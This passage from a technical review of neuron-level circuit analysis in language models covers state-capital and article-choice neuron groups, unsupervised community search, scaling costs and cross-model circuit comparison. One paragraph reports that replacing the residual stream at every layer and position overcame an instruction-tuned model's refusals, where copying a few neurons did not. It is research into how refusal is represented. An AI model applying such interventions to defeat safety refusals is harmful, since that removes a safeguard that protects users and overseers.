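| Say a capital | 4 | the point where a capital's name comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", for one neuron |

To test the clusters, they multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". When they suppressed the Texas cluster, the model named the capitals of other states, as we would expect if it first works out "Texas" and then looks up the capital.

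The six clusters match categories that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce that study and chose the 23 neurons by hand. They also chose a factor for each cluster, which gave every cluster several chances to produce the expected change. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons.

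A test of one neuron avoids most of these problems. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 has a label about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues set it to between 0 and 2 times its normal activation on 50 questions about different cities. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

A small exploratory study, about 20 hours of work by one person, examined a similar question in Gemma 2 2B. The author copied neuron activations from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas, ranking neurons by the change in activation times the gradient. Copying the top neurons in layer 19 reduced Austin's lead over Sacramento from 6.15 logits to 0.43. According to the gradient estimate, a single neuron accounted for most of this reduction.

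With neurons from several layers, Sacramento overtook Austin in nine of 12 set-ups, sometimes with as few as five neurons. Randomly chosen neurons had little effect. These results are preliminary because the main experiments used a single pair of prompts. A commenter pointed out that sorting by gradient would find a few neurons with large effects even in a network whose neurons were random.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task

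A study that starts from a task can find only neurons for that task. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Half of their main text came from educational web pages, and the rest came equally from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. The search had four steps:

1. For each prompt, score every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient, and list the top five in each layer.
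2. Link two neurons if they appear on the same prompts far more often than one would expect from how often each appears.
3. Divide the resulting network into communities, groups of neurons with many strong links to one another. Do this at six levels of detail and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on another ten million prompts.

The second step prevents common neurons from dominating the network. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1% of a million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 100 prompts, so a count of 100 would be no reason to link them, but 400 would.

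A community can have neurons in many layers, and Shilov and colleagues tested it on various sets of those layers. The community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same set of layers. In each test, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

- **Necessity:** removing the community must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
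- **Sufficiency:** removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers must leave the prediction nearly unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** removing the community and the other neurons together must change the prediction, again by at least 0.7.

The last two tests leave the "always on" neurons running. Without the third test, a community could pass the sufficiency test just because the model didn't need those layers on that prompt. If the model had given a token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that probability had fallen to about 0.5, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean it had fallen to about 0.82.

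Thousands of communities passed on at least some prompts. These are some of the examples:

| Function | Neurons | Layers | Prompt | Top prediction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |
| Choose the ending of an ordinal | 21 | 9 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |
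| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 1 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Shilov and colleagues looked especially closely at the community of six redundant neurons for vowels after "an" described earlier, with one neuron each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows the community is specific to the article, but it could still be inactive on many other prompts that end in "an". To check, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed on them.

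| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four "always on" ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability was initially 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. After "Diagnostic services play an", removing the six neurons changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial", which fits the meaning but cannot follow "an". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The community also had little effect in set phrases such as "to give you an example".

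Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers. This may be because some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts where the community passed. In the six layers, they kept only the subset being tested and the "always on" neurons. The test showed, as noted earlier, that the model can lose any one of the six with almost no effect.

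| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |

| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect by itself, but the model doesn't need it, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 produce almost the same result. As in Yavuz's subset experiments, several different combinations are enough. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" because the neurons all promote the same outcome with different strengths.

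Other communities depend much more on one neuron. A community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a file called Delta.exe. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the community's average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How many prompts the communities explain

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", which only means that the community accounts for what the MLP neurons in at least one layer contribute at the last token, while the attention heads and all the other layers run normally. The share falls to 8.7% if a single community has to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons are enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

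Some communities would pass the tests by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and the layers it covered. In the comparison of scoring methods mentioned earlier, which used one million prompts for discovery, the shuffled communities explained about 3% of the test prompts, compared with 10% for the real ones. A shuffled community can presumably pass if it includes one very influential neuron. The 3% baseline is for explaining at least one layer, so it isn't comparable to the 3.3% figure for twelve layers. A shuffled community would be much less likely to explain that many.

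Shilov and colleagues also had a language model classify 5,281 communities found at one level of detail. The table gives each class's share of the prompts these communities explain, then its share of the communities.

| Behaviour | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
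| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a partly written word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Common phrases are the largest class on both measures. Grammar has few communities, but each applies to many prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, makes up only 2.9% of the explained prompts. Communities at this level of detail explain 5.7% of all held-out prompts, so those for retrieval and computation explain fewer than one in 500. The tasks that researchers have studied most closely, such as naming capital cities and doing sums, are therefore far from typical of what the search found. The classes are approximate, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

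### Behaviour without a known neuron group

The search found no community for about 90% of prompts, though the behaviour on some of them may depend on a small group of neurons that the search missed. The gradient scores miss some important neurons, and rare behaviours may not have appeared often enough in the discovery text. At each level of detail, the method assigns each neuron to only one community, although a neuron could take part in several mechanisms.

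More basically, Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token, so their method would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. They also left out the last two layers, where the scores were less concentrated in a few neurons. And a prompt counts as unexplained if removing the tested layers doesn't change the prediction enough. For all these reasons, 10.3% is not an upper limit.

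Small neuron groups are clearest for choices with few acceptable answers, such as an article, a verb form, a closing bracket or a sum of two small numbers. Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may reserve neurons for frequent computations that require a precise answer, because this reduces interference from other functions. They have not tested this, and frequent behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

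No one has yet shown a comparable set of reusable neurons for open-ended writing or longer reasoning. Tigges and colleagues found that a model can do without most of its weaker activations, but the strong activations it depends on could differ from prompt to prompt.

A few neurons may not control whether a model refuses harmful requests. In the exploratory Gemma study, copying neuron activations at the end of the prompt shifted the instruction-tuned model's scores by 5 to 7 logits but did not overcome its refusals. Replacing the residual stream at every layer and position did overcome them. The author concluded that refusal depends on a computation spread over the whole prompt, although this conclusion rests on only a few examples.

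## What the analysis costs as models grow

Researchers found most of these neuron groups in models with about 8 billion parameters. A larger model has more neurons to test by patching, and each run takes more computation. Gradient methods score all the neurons at once, so the computation they need grows only with the size of the model. But labelling neurons, training feature dictionaries and interpreting a circuit can take far more resources than finding the circuit.

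### Counting the passes

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons. On a 20-token prompt, patching every head separately at every position takes 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 forward passes, and patching every neuron the same way takes 9,175,040. Each method also needs a clean run and a corrupted run, which the table includes. The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes, a common approximation.

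| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every neuron | 9,175,042 | 0 | 9,175,042 |
| Patch every head | 20,482 | 0 | 20,482 |
| GradDrop | 2 | 32 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 12 | 10 | 32 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The row for integrated gradients applies when each step changes every layer at once. Changing one layer at a time would take 320 backward passes.

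The time for each pass can be estimated from the number of operations, which is about two per parameter per token, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ for 20 tokens in this model. An Nvidia A100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, paid about $1.79 per GPU-hour. The next table uses these figures to estimate the cost of patching every neuron at 20 positions. The last column is for 300 prompt pairs, as Arora and colleagues used for each type of agreement sentence.

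| Model | Neurons | GPU time per prompt pair | Dollars for 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 30 seconds | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 6.5 hours | 3,500 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,293,760 | 290 hours | 150,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,709,248 | 4,800 hours | 2.6 million |

These estimates are based on a GPU processing many patched runs together. Reusing stored values could reduce them further. For example, patching a neuron in layer 16 at the tenth token leaves the earlier layers and tokens unchanged, so their values don't need to be recomputed. Averaged over all layers and positions, this cuts the arithmetic by about three quarters. Patching every neuron is therefore practical for a single task in an 8-billion-parameter model, though it would still miss neurons that matter only in combination.

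Patching only at the last token would cut the compute by a factor of 20, but it would miss many neurons that matter at earlier tokens. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran web text through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token's score. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time.

### Edges

A neuron can affect neurons in later layers, at its own position or at later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 496 pairs of layers, with 14,336² pairs of neurons in each. A 20-token prompt has 210 allowed pairs of positions, so the number of possible edges is

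$$496 \times 14{,}336^2 \times 210 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{13}$$

At two bytes each, the scores for one prompt would fill 43 terabytes.

Researchers therefore prune the neurons before they score any edges. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues kept the top 1,000 neurons, which allows at most 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 edges. They then kept only the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons above a threshold, which allows at most 32,896 edges.

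Even after pruning, scoring edges takes more compute than scoring neurons. One backward pass gives the effect of all earlier neurons on a single target, so 1,000 targets can take 1,000 backward passes. Arora and colleagues ran these calculations one after another and acknowledge that this leaves much of the GPU's capacity idle.

Pruning can also remove a mechanism that is spread over many neurons. If 1,000 neurons each contributed 0.1% of the total score, together they would account for all of it, but the 0.5% threshold used for the Dallas question would remove them all.

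### Memory

Storing the activations of all 458,752 neurons on a 20-token prompt takes 18 megabytes at 2 bytes per activation, while the model's weights take 16 gigabytes. Activation storage grows in proportion to prompt length, reaching 1.8 gigabytes at 2,000 tokens and 117 gigabytes at 128,000. Storage for attention weights grows with the square of prompt length because each head has one weight for every pair of positions. It takes 0.8 megabytes at 20 tokens and 8 gigabytes at 2,000.

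Storing activations for a large body of text is much harder. For 10 billion tokens, the neuron activations alone would take about 9 petabytes, so researchers usually keep only the passages that activate each neuron most strongly. The dataset in *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* has 32 such passages of 64 tokens for each neuron in Llama 3 8B. These 14.7 million passages would take about 6 gigabytes, including an activation for every token. But anyone who later wants to study weaker activations has to run the text through the model again.

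### Labels for every neuron

Choi and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, labelled all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions of the positive activations and 25 of the negative ones, and the researchers kept the description from each set that best predicted the activations.

Writing the descriptions took 50.8 billion input tokens and cost $15,951. Scoring them took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174. The total comes to about 4.6 cents per neuron. This doesn't include finding the passages that activate each neuron. Running 10 billion tokens through the model once to find them would add about $640 at the same price per GPU-hour.

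For comparison, a human expert took six hours to describe 100 neurons, considering only one sign of each. At that rate, describing every neuron once would take 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

The cost of labeling neurons with a language model depends on the number of neurons rather than the size of the model being analyzed, so labels remain fairly cheap as models grow. At 4.6 cents per neuron, labeling Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $310,000. *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the open-source interpretability platform Neuronpedia, lists a November 2026 release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, they would cover only 15% of the neurons.

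### Dictionaries for every model

Neuron circuits use the model's own neurons, but feature circuits need SAEs or transcoders trained on that model. Llama Scope, the collection that Arora and colleagues used, contains 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B alone, with two dictionary sizes for each of four places in each of 32 layers.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models in 2024, with more than 400 SAEs in the main release. Google DeepMind reported using over 20% of the computation that trained GPT-3 and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. At the A100 speed and price above, that computation would cost roughly $250,000, about 12 times as much as labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

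Dictionaries also take memory during the analysis. An SAE with 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 268 million weights. SAEs for all 32 of Llama's layers have 8.6 billion weights in total, more than the model. Arora and colleagues point out that neuron circuits avoid this memory use. The 32 SAEs also contain more than a million features to label, over twice the number of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an automated method for labelling SAE features, which can be too numerous to interpret by hand.

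A researcher can avoid most of the training cost by choosing a model with public dictionaries. Neuronpedia lists separate SAE releases for models including Gemma 2, 3 and 4, several generations of Qwen, OLMo 3 and two Llama models.

### Testing every neuron with one question

Testing every neuron takes much less compute when the test is simple. One online project pushed each neuron in a model up and then down, asking "Who are you?" each time. The model had 442,368 neurons, the same number as Qwen3 8B, which produced 884,736 replies. Of these, 34,220 (3.9%) described the speaker as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 were off topic. The project has applied the same procedure to other models.

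If each question and reply together were 100 tokens long, a sweep of an 8-billion-parameter model would need about three GPU-hours of arithmetic. In practice it would take longer because models generate text one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently. The sweep takes little compute because it uses one question and two pushes per neuron, while a circuit search covers many prompts and treats each position separately.

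Strongly changing a neuron's activation shows what text the neuron can make a model produce, which may differ from its effect at normal activation. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried to give Qwen3.5-4B the style of a chat partner who is guarded but sometimes warm. They first tried four published recipes that each steer a single neuron, and none produced the style. One recipe, for a "Partner" neuron, mostly made the model insert words such as "partner".

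They then found a better candidate without a sweep. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran the 16 replies through the model, and ranked the neurons by the difference in activation between the two kinds of reply. After some trial and error, they settled on a neuron in layer 9. Pushing it raised three AI raters' average distance ratings from about 1.1 to between 2.6 and 3.0 on a five-point scale. But equally strong pushes to random neurons in the same layer raised some averages as high as 2.0. An odd reply in a sweep therefore only suggests a neuron to test, and a proper test takes more prompts and comparisons with random neurons.

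### Human time

An early analysis of a large model suggests that interpretation can be harder to scale than computation. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, gets from the right answer to the corresponding letter on multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and other standard methods still worked at this size, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and whole MLP layers that directly affect the choice of letter.

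Explaining those heads was harder. Some appeared to represent an option by its place in the list, such as "the second item". This explanation worked reasonably well for the usual letters, but only partially when the researchers used random letters. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the analysis had 5,200 components to consider, counting each MLP layer as one. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons would have added millions more.

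Analyzing small models takes time too. The exploratory Gemma 2 2B study in *do we need sparsity afterall* took about 20 hours, and Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons of the Dallas circuit by hand.

*ADAG* automates much of that sorting. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and have similar effects on the output, then uses language models to describe each group. On the state-capitals task, predictions based on its descriptions of what activates a group had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real values, compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the averages were 0.81 for *ADAG* and 0.65 for humans. The comparison somewhat favours *ADAG*, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

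### What each new model adds

Some costs recur with every model, while others recur only when the architecture or the tokenizer changes.

| Work | When researchers have to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Developing a scoring or labelling method | rarely |
| Adapting the code, for example to Gemma's extra normalisation | for each new architecture |
| Training a small model to score neuron labels | for each new tokenizer, in the Transluce method |
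| Collecting activations, labelling neurons, training dictionaries | for each new model |
| Running gradients, checking them by patching, interpreting the circuit | for each task in each model |

The scoring model that Choi and colleagues trained predicts one activation for each Llama token, so *ADAG* uses it only for models with the Llama 3 tokenizer. For Gemma or Qwen, a researcher would have to train another scoring model or use a slower general-purpose one. Prompts are easier to reuse, as long as each pair still lines up token by token in the new model.

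Researchers know little about neuron circuits in models with more than 100 billion parameters. *ADAG* analyzes Qwen3 32B, and Tigges and colleagues studied a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata's preliminary audits extend to the much larger Kimi K3, but they examine what individual neurons do, not complete circuits. Other researchers have steered concepts in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which shows that interventions are possible at this scale but not how the models carry out a task. Anthropic has traced circuits in its Claude models, whose sizes are not public.

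Computation alone doesn't explain the gap. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so the model needs at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. But scoring all its neurons with RelP on 300 short prompt pairs would take less than three GPU-minutes of arithmetic, and patching the top 1,000 neurons on every pair about 11 GPU-hours. It isn't clear how accurate the scores would be, since RelP did worst in the largest model Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.

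## How to compare circuits, within one model and between two

A neuron-level circuit is a list of neurons, but neuron 500 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has no counterpart by position in Mistral 7B, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping neurons 500 and 501 together with their input and output weights doesn't change the layer's output, since the layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The two models also differ in depth, width and vocabulary.

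A researcher has to decide what counts as the same neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of similarity. Two models can produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or contain individual parts with the same specialised function. Two models could both work out "Texas" before "Austin" using neurons that don't correspond one to one, so failing to find matching neurons doesn't show that the models solve the task differently.

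### Matching by activation

The most direct method is to run the same text through both models and look for neurons that are active in the same places. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of a neuron in each model at position $t$, their Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. Suppose a Gemma neuron has activations (0, 4, 0, 0) on four words and a Mistral neuron has (0, 3, 1, 0). Both average 1, so the deviations are (−1, 3, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, 0, −1). The products of the deviations add up to 8 and the squares to 12 and 6, which gives 8/√72 = 0.94.

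Correlation ignores scale, which helps because the raw size of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention. Its sign is also a convention, so the absolute value of the correlation is a better measure in gated models. A Mistral neuron with activations (0, −6, −2, 0) has a correlation of −0.94 with the Gemma neuron, and is as good a match as a neuron with a correlation of 0.94.

Two models' tokenizers may split the same text differently, which complicates the calculation. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) moves through both token sequences in parallel, extending whichever is behind until the two stretches cover the same text. It then takes the activation at the last token of each stretch.

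The best match for a neuron can also look good by luck. Mistral 7B offers 458,752 candidates, and the best of so many will usually correlate somewhat with any given Gemma neuron. Gurnee and colleagues subtract a baseline for this. They randomly mix the neurons of each layer in the second model, which keeps the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons, and find the best correlation again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$, averaged over a set $M$ of other models, is

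$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed neuron. If the best real match is 0.94 and the best mixed one is 0.30, the excess is 0.64.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this to five versions of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Neurons with a close match in one other version usually had one in all the others, typically at a similar depth.

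Unlike most neurons, the universal neurons had large weights and were mostly inactive but occasionally very active. Many had a clear function, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current word. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same threshold to follow such neurons through training.

Gurnee and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and training data, the easiest conditions for finding matches. If the neurons in a 200-neuron circuit were no more universal than average, only two or three would have a match even in another training run of the same model. Circuit neurons may well be more universal than average, since universal neurons tend to have large weights, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test circuits.

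### Matching by causal role

Two neurons can also match in their effect on the output. To test this, a researcher can knock out each one on the same prompts and record the drop in logit difference as a share of the clean value. Suppose that knocking out a neuron in Gemma lowers the difference by about a tenth on sentences with plural subjects and leaves it unchanged on sentences with singular ones. If knocking out a neuron in Mistral does the same, the two neurons have the same role in that task, though they may respond to quite different text outside it.

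Matching neurons by their effects on a task is closer to what a circuit describes than matching them by general activation, but it easily produces false matches when there are few prompts. Most neurons have almost no effect on any given task, and among hundreds of thousands some will have similar effects by chance. Redundancy also causes missed matches, because one model may have several interchangeable neurons where the other has one.

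Some roles can be defined without pairing neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights of GPT-2 models to identify neurons that raise or lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Other neurons make the whole prediction more or less certain, and still others effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. Researchers can look for the same roles in another model family and compare how many neurons have each role and in which layers. In GPT-2, the neurons that suppress a set of tokens usually come in later layers than those that promote one. The search for neurons that control certainty would need to be adapted for newer families, because in GPT-2 these neurons work through the final LayerNorm.

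### Matching learned features

Comparing learned features can avoid the mismatch between individual neurons. The simplest approach is to train a separate SAE on each model and pair the features by correlation, as with neurons, but this usually pairs only a minority of them. Ognev and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained SAEs learn mostly different features even when only the random seed differs, so an unpaired feature may reflect the SAE rather than the model.

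A crosscoder avoids the pairing step by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single activation $f_i$ but a separate direction for each model:

$$x^A \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

If the two directions of a feature have similar lengths, both models use it. If the lengths are 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B, the feature belongs mainly to model A. The lengths rarely reach zero because training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a variant that divides the features in advance into shared, A-only and B-only groups and forces the unused directions to zero. This constraint alone doesn't stop the same concept from appearing in both the A-only and B-only groups.

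The training objective's bias towards shared features matters most when the models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one and concludes that the standard objective makes such models seem to have more in common than they do. The crosscoder's features also didn't fall into three clear groups (one for each model and one shared), although they usually do when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version.

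Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the active features for all four models are selected jointly half the time and from one randomly chosen model the other half. Training with single-model selection lets researchers later use the dictionary while running only one model.

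The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' residual streams, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. Its feature activations correlated between models 1.8 times as strongly as those of SAEs paired after training. A standard crosscoder explained 68–69% of the variance in Qwen, Llama and OLMo but only 23% in Gemma, so its features would be a poor guide to what Gemma shares with the others.

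Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement between models in a shared dictionary comes partly from its training, because the method explicitly rewards features that reconstruct every model. Their evidence that written descriptions of features transfer between models is more independent, since training didn't optimise for that transfer. The features describe the residual stream, so matching them doesn't identify the neurons that compute them.

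### Matching with a trained map

A researcher can instead train a map that converts one model's activations into the other's. A linear map can find correspondences that one-to-one matching misses, such as a Mistral neuron that behaves like the average of two Gemma neurons. The map also allows a causal test, in which the researcher converts an activation from Gemma, inserts it into Mistral and checks whether Mistral's answer changes as expected. Gao and colleagues trained bridges between sparse and dense models that work this way, and a recent method called Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment also relies on a trained mapping.

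A flexible map can create part of the correspondence it is meant to detect. A linear map between the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B has 9.4 million weights. If both models represent whether a noun is plural, the map can learn to translate that information even if the models use it in different ways. The map therefore needs testing on held-out text and tasks, preferably compared with a map trained in the same way on a network with random weights.

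### Measuring the overlap

Once two circuits refer to the same set of parts, the usual measure of their overlap is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 200 neurons each that share 100 contain 300 distinct neurons between them, so $J$ is 100/300 ≈ 0.33. The index can make circuits seem less alike than they are, since each of these shares half its neurons with the other. For circuits of equal size, the fraction of each circuit that is shared is $2J/(1+J)$.

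Circuit size affects the index in two ways. If a circuit of 100 neurons lies inside one of 400, their $J$ is only 0.25. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. If each circuit contains a fraction $p$ of all the parts, chosen at random, the expected $J$ is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the parts and 0.18 for circuits with 30%.

Between models, $J$ also depends on how many neurons have a match. Suppose 60 of the 200 neurons in a Gemma circuit have a counterpart in Mistral, and 40 of those counterparts are in Mistral's 200-neuron circuit. Then $J$ is 40/360 = 0.11, although the circuits share two-thirds of the matched neurons. Reporting the number of matches separately prevents a weak matching method from looking like a difference between circuits.

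### Making the two experiments comparable

**Prompts.** Both models should be able to solve the prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), Llama 3.2 3B answered all the addition problems correctly, and Gemma 2 2B answered 80% correctly. On true-or-false logic problems, where guessing gives about 50%, Gemma scored 64%, Llama 72% and Qwen3 4B 88%. A circuit for Gemma on that task would partly describe how it guesses. Keeping only prompts that every model solves avoids this but leaves a smaller and easier set.

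The correct and incorrect answers should each be a single token in both models' vocabularies. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) could study addition only in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers. If longer answers are unavoidable, one can compare their first tokens, provided these differ, or sum the log probabilities of each answer's tokens. Token positions should be matched by function, such as "the last token of the subject", because token 7 may belong to a different word in each model.

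Faithfulness is easier to compare between models than raw logit differences, which have different scales in different models. But it becomes unstable when the full model and the fully ablated one have similar scores. Rai and colleagues had to drop one comparison in Qwen2.5 7B for this reason. One circuit had an apparent faithfulness of 2.49, and scores for the same circuit could differ by about 1.2 between samples of the test prompts.

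Circuits being compared should also be scored the same way, with the rest of the model ablated the same way. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

**Size.** If two circuits are matched by percentage, they have different numbers of neurons in each model. Ten percent is 22,938 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and 35,021 in Qwen3 4B. Matching by number gives the larger model a smaller share, and matching by faithfulness lets the size vary. Each choice can affect the result, so it is safest to plot faithfulness against size for each model and check whether the comparison gives the same result at several sizes.

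### How much circuits vary within one model

Even with all this held constant, a second search in the same model rarely finds the same circuit. Rai and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names but not the rule for the answer. In the indirect-object task, for example, they added a third person or replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each version, they found a circuit made up of the top 5% of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers.

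The table gives their overlaps alongside those from Li and Subramani, whose circuits are sets of components or neurons instead of connections, so the two groups of figures are only roughly comparable.

| What differs between the two circuits | Parts | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (random circuits) | connections | 0.026 |
| Which half of the same prompts | connections | 0.58 |
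| Version of the task, average for each kind of change | connections | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Task | heads and MLP layers | 0.56 |
| Scoring method, same task | heads and MLP layers | 0.23 |
| Scoring method, same task | neurons | 0.16 |

Circuits found from two halves of the same prompt set overlap by only 0.58, so an overlap of 0.55 between two versions of a task is no evidence that the model handles them differently. The scoring method affects overlap even more. Integrated gradients and RelP produced circuits for the same task that overlapped less than the circuits integrated gradients produced for two different tasks.

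Rai and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They counted a failure only if the circuit's faithfulness fell below that of the other version's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts, typically 5.6 percentage points. Of 136 pairs, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in seven.

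Overlap predicted these results poorly. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a $J$ of 0.36, yet on either task's prompts the two circuits were equally faithful to two decimal places. The circuits for two versions of the indirect-object task had a higher $J$, 0.47, but neither transferred to the other version.

Transfer between two circuits can work much better in one direction than in the other. In a task where Qwen2.5 had to recall which of eight objects was in a given box, the circuit for the first box in the list had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit had a faithfulness of 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the 0.80 for the first box's own circuit.

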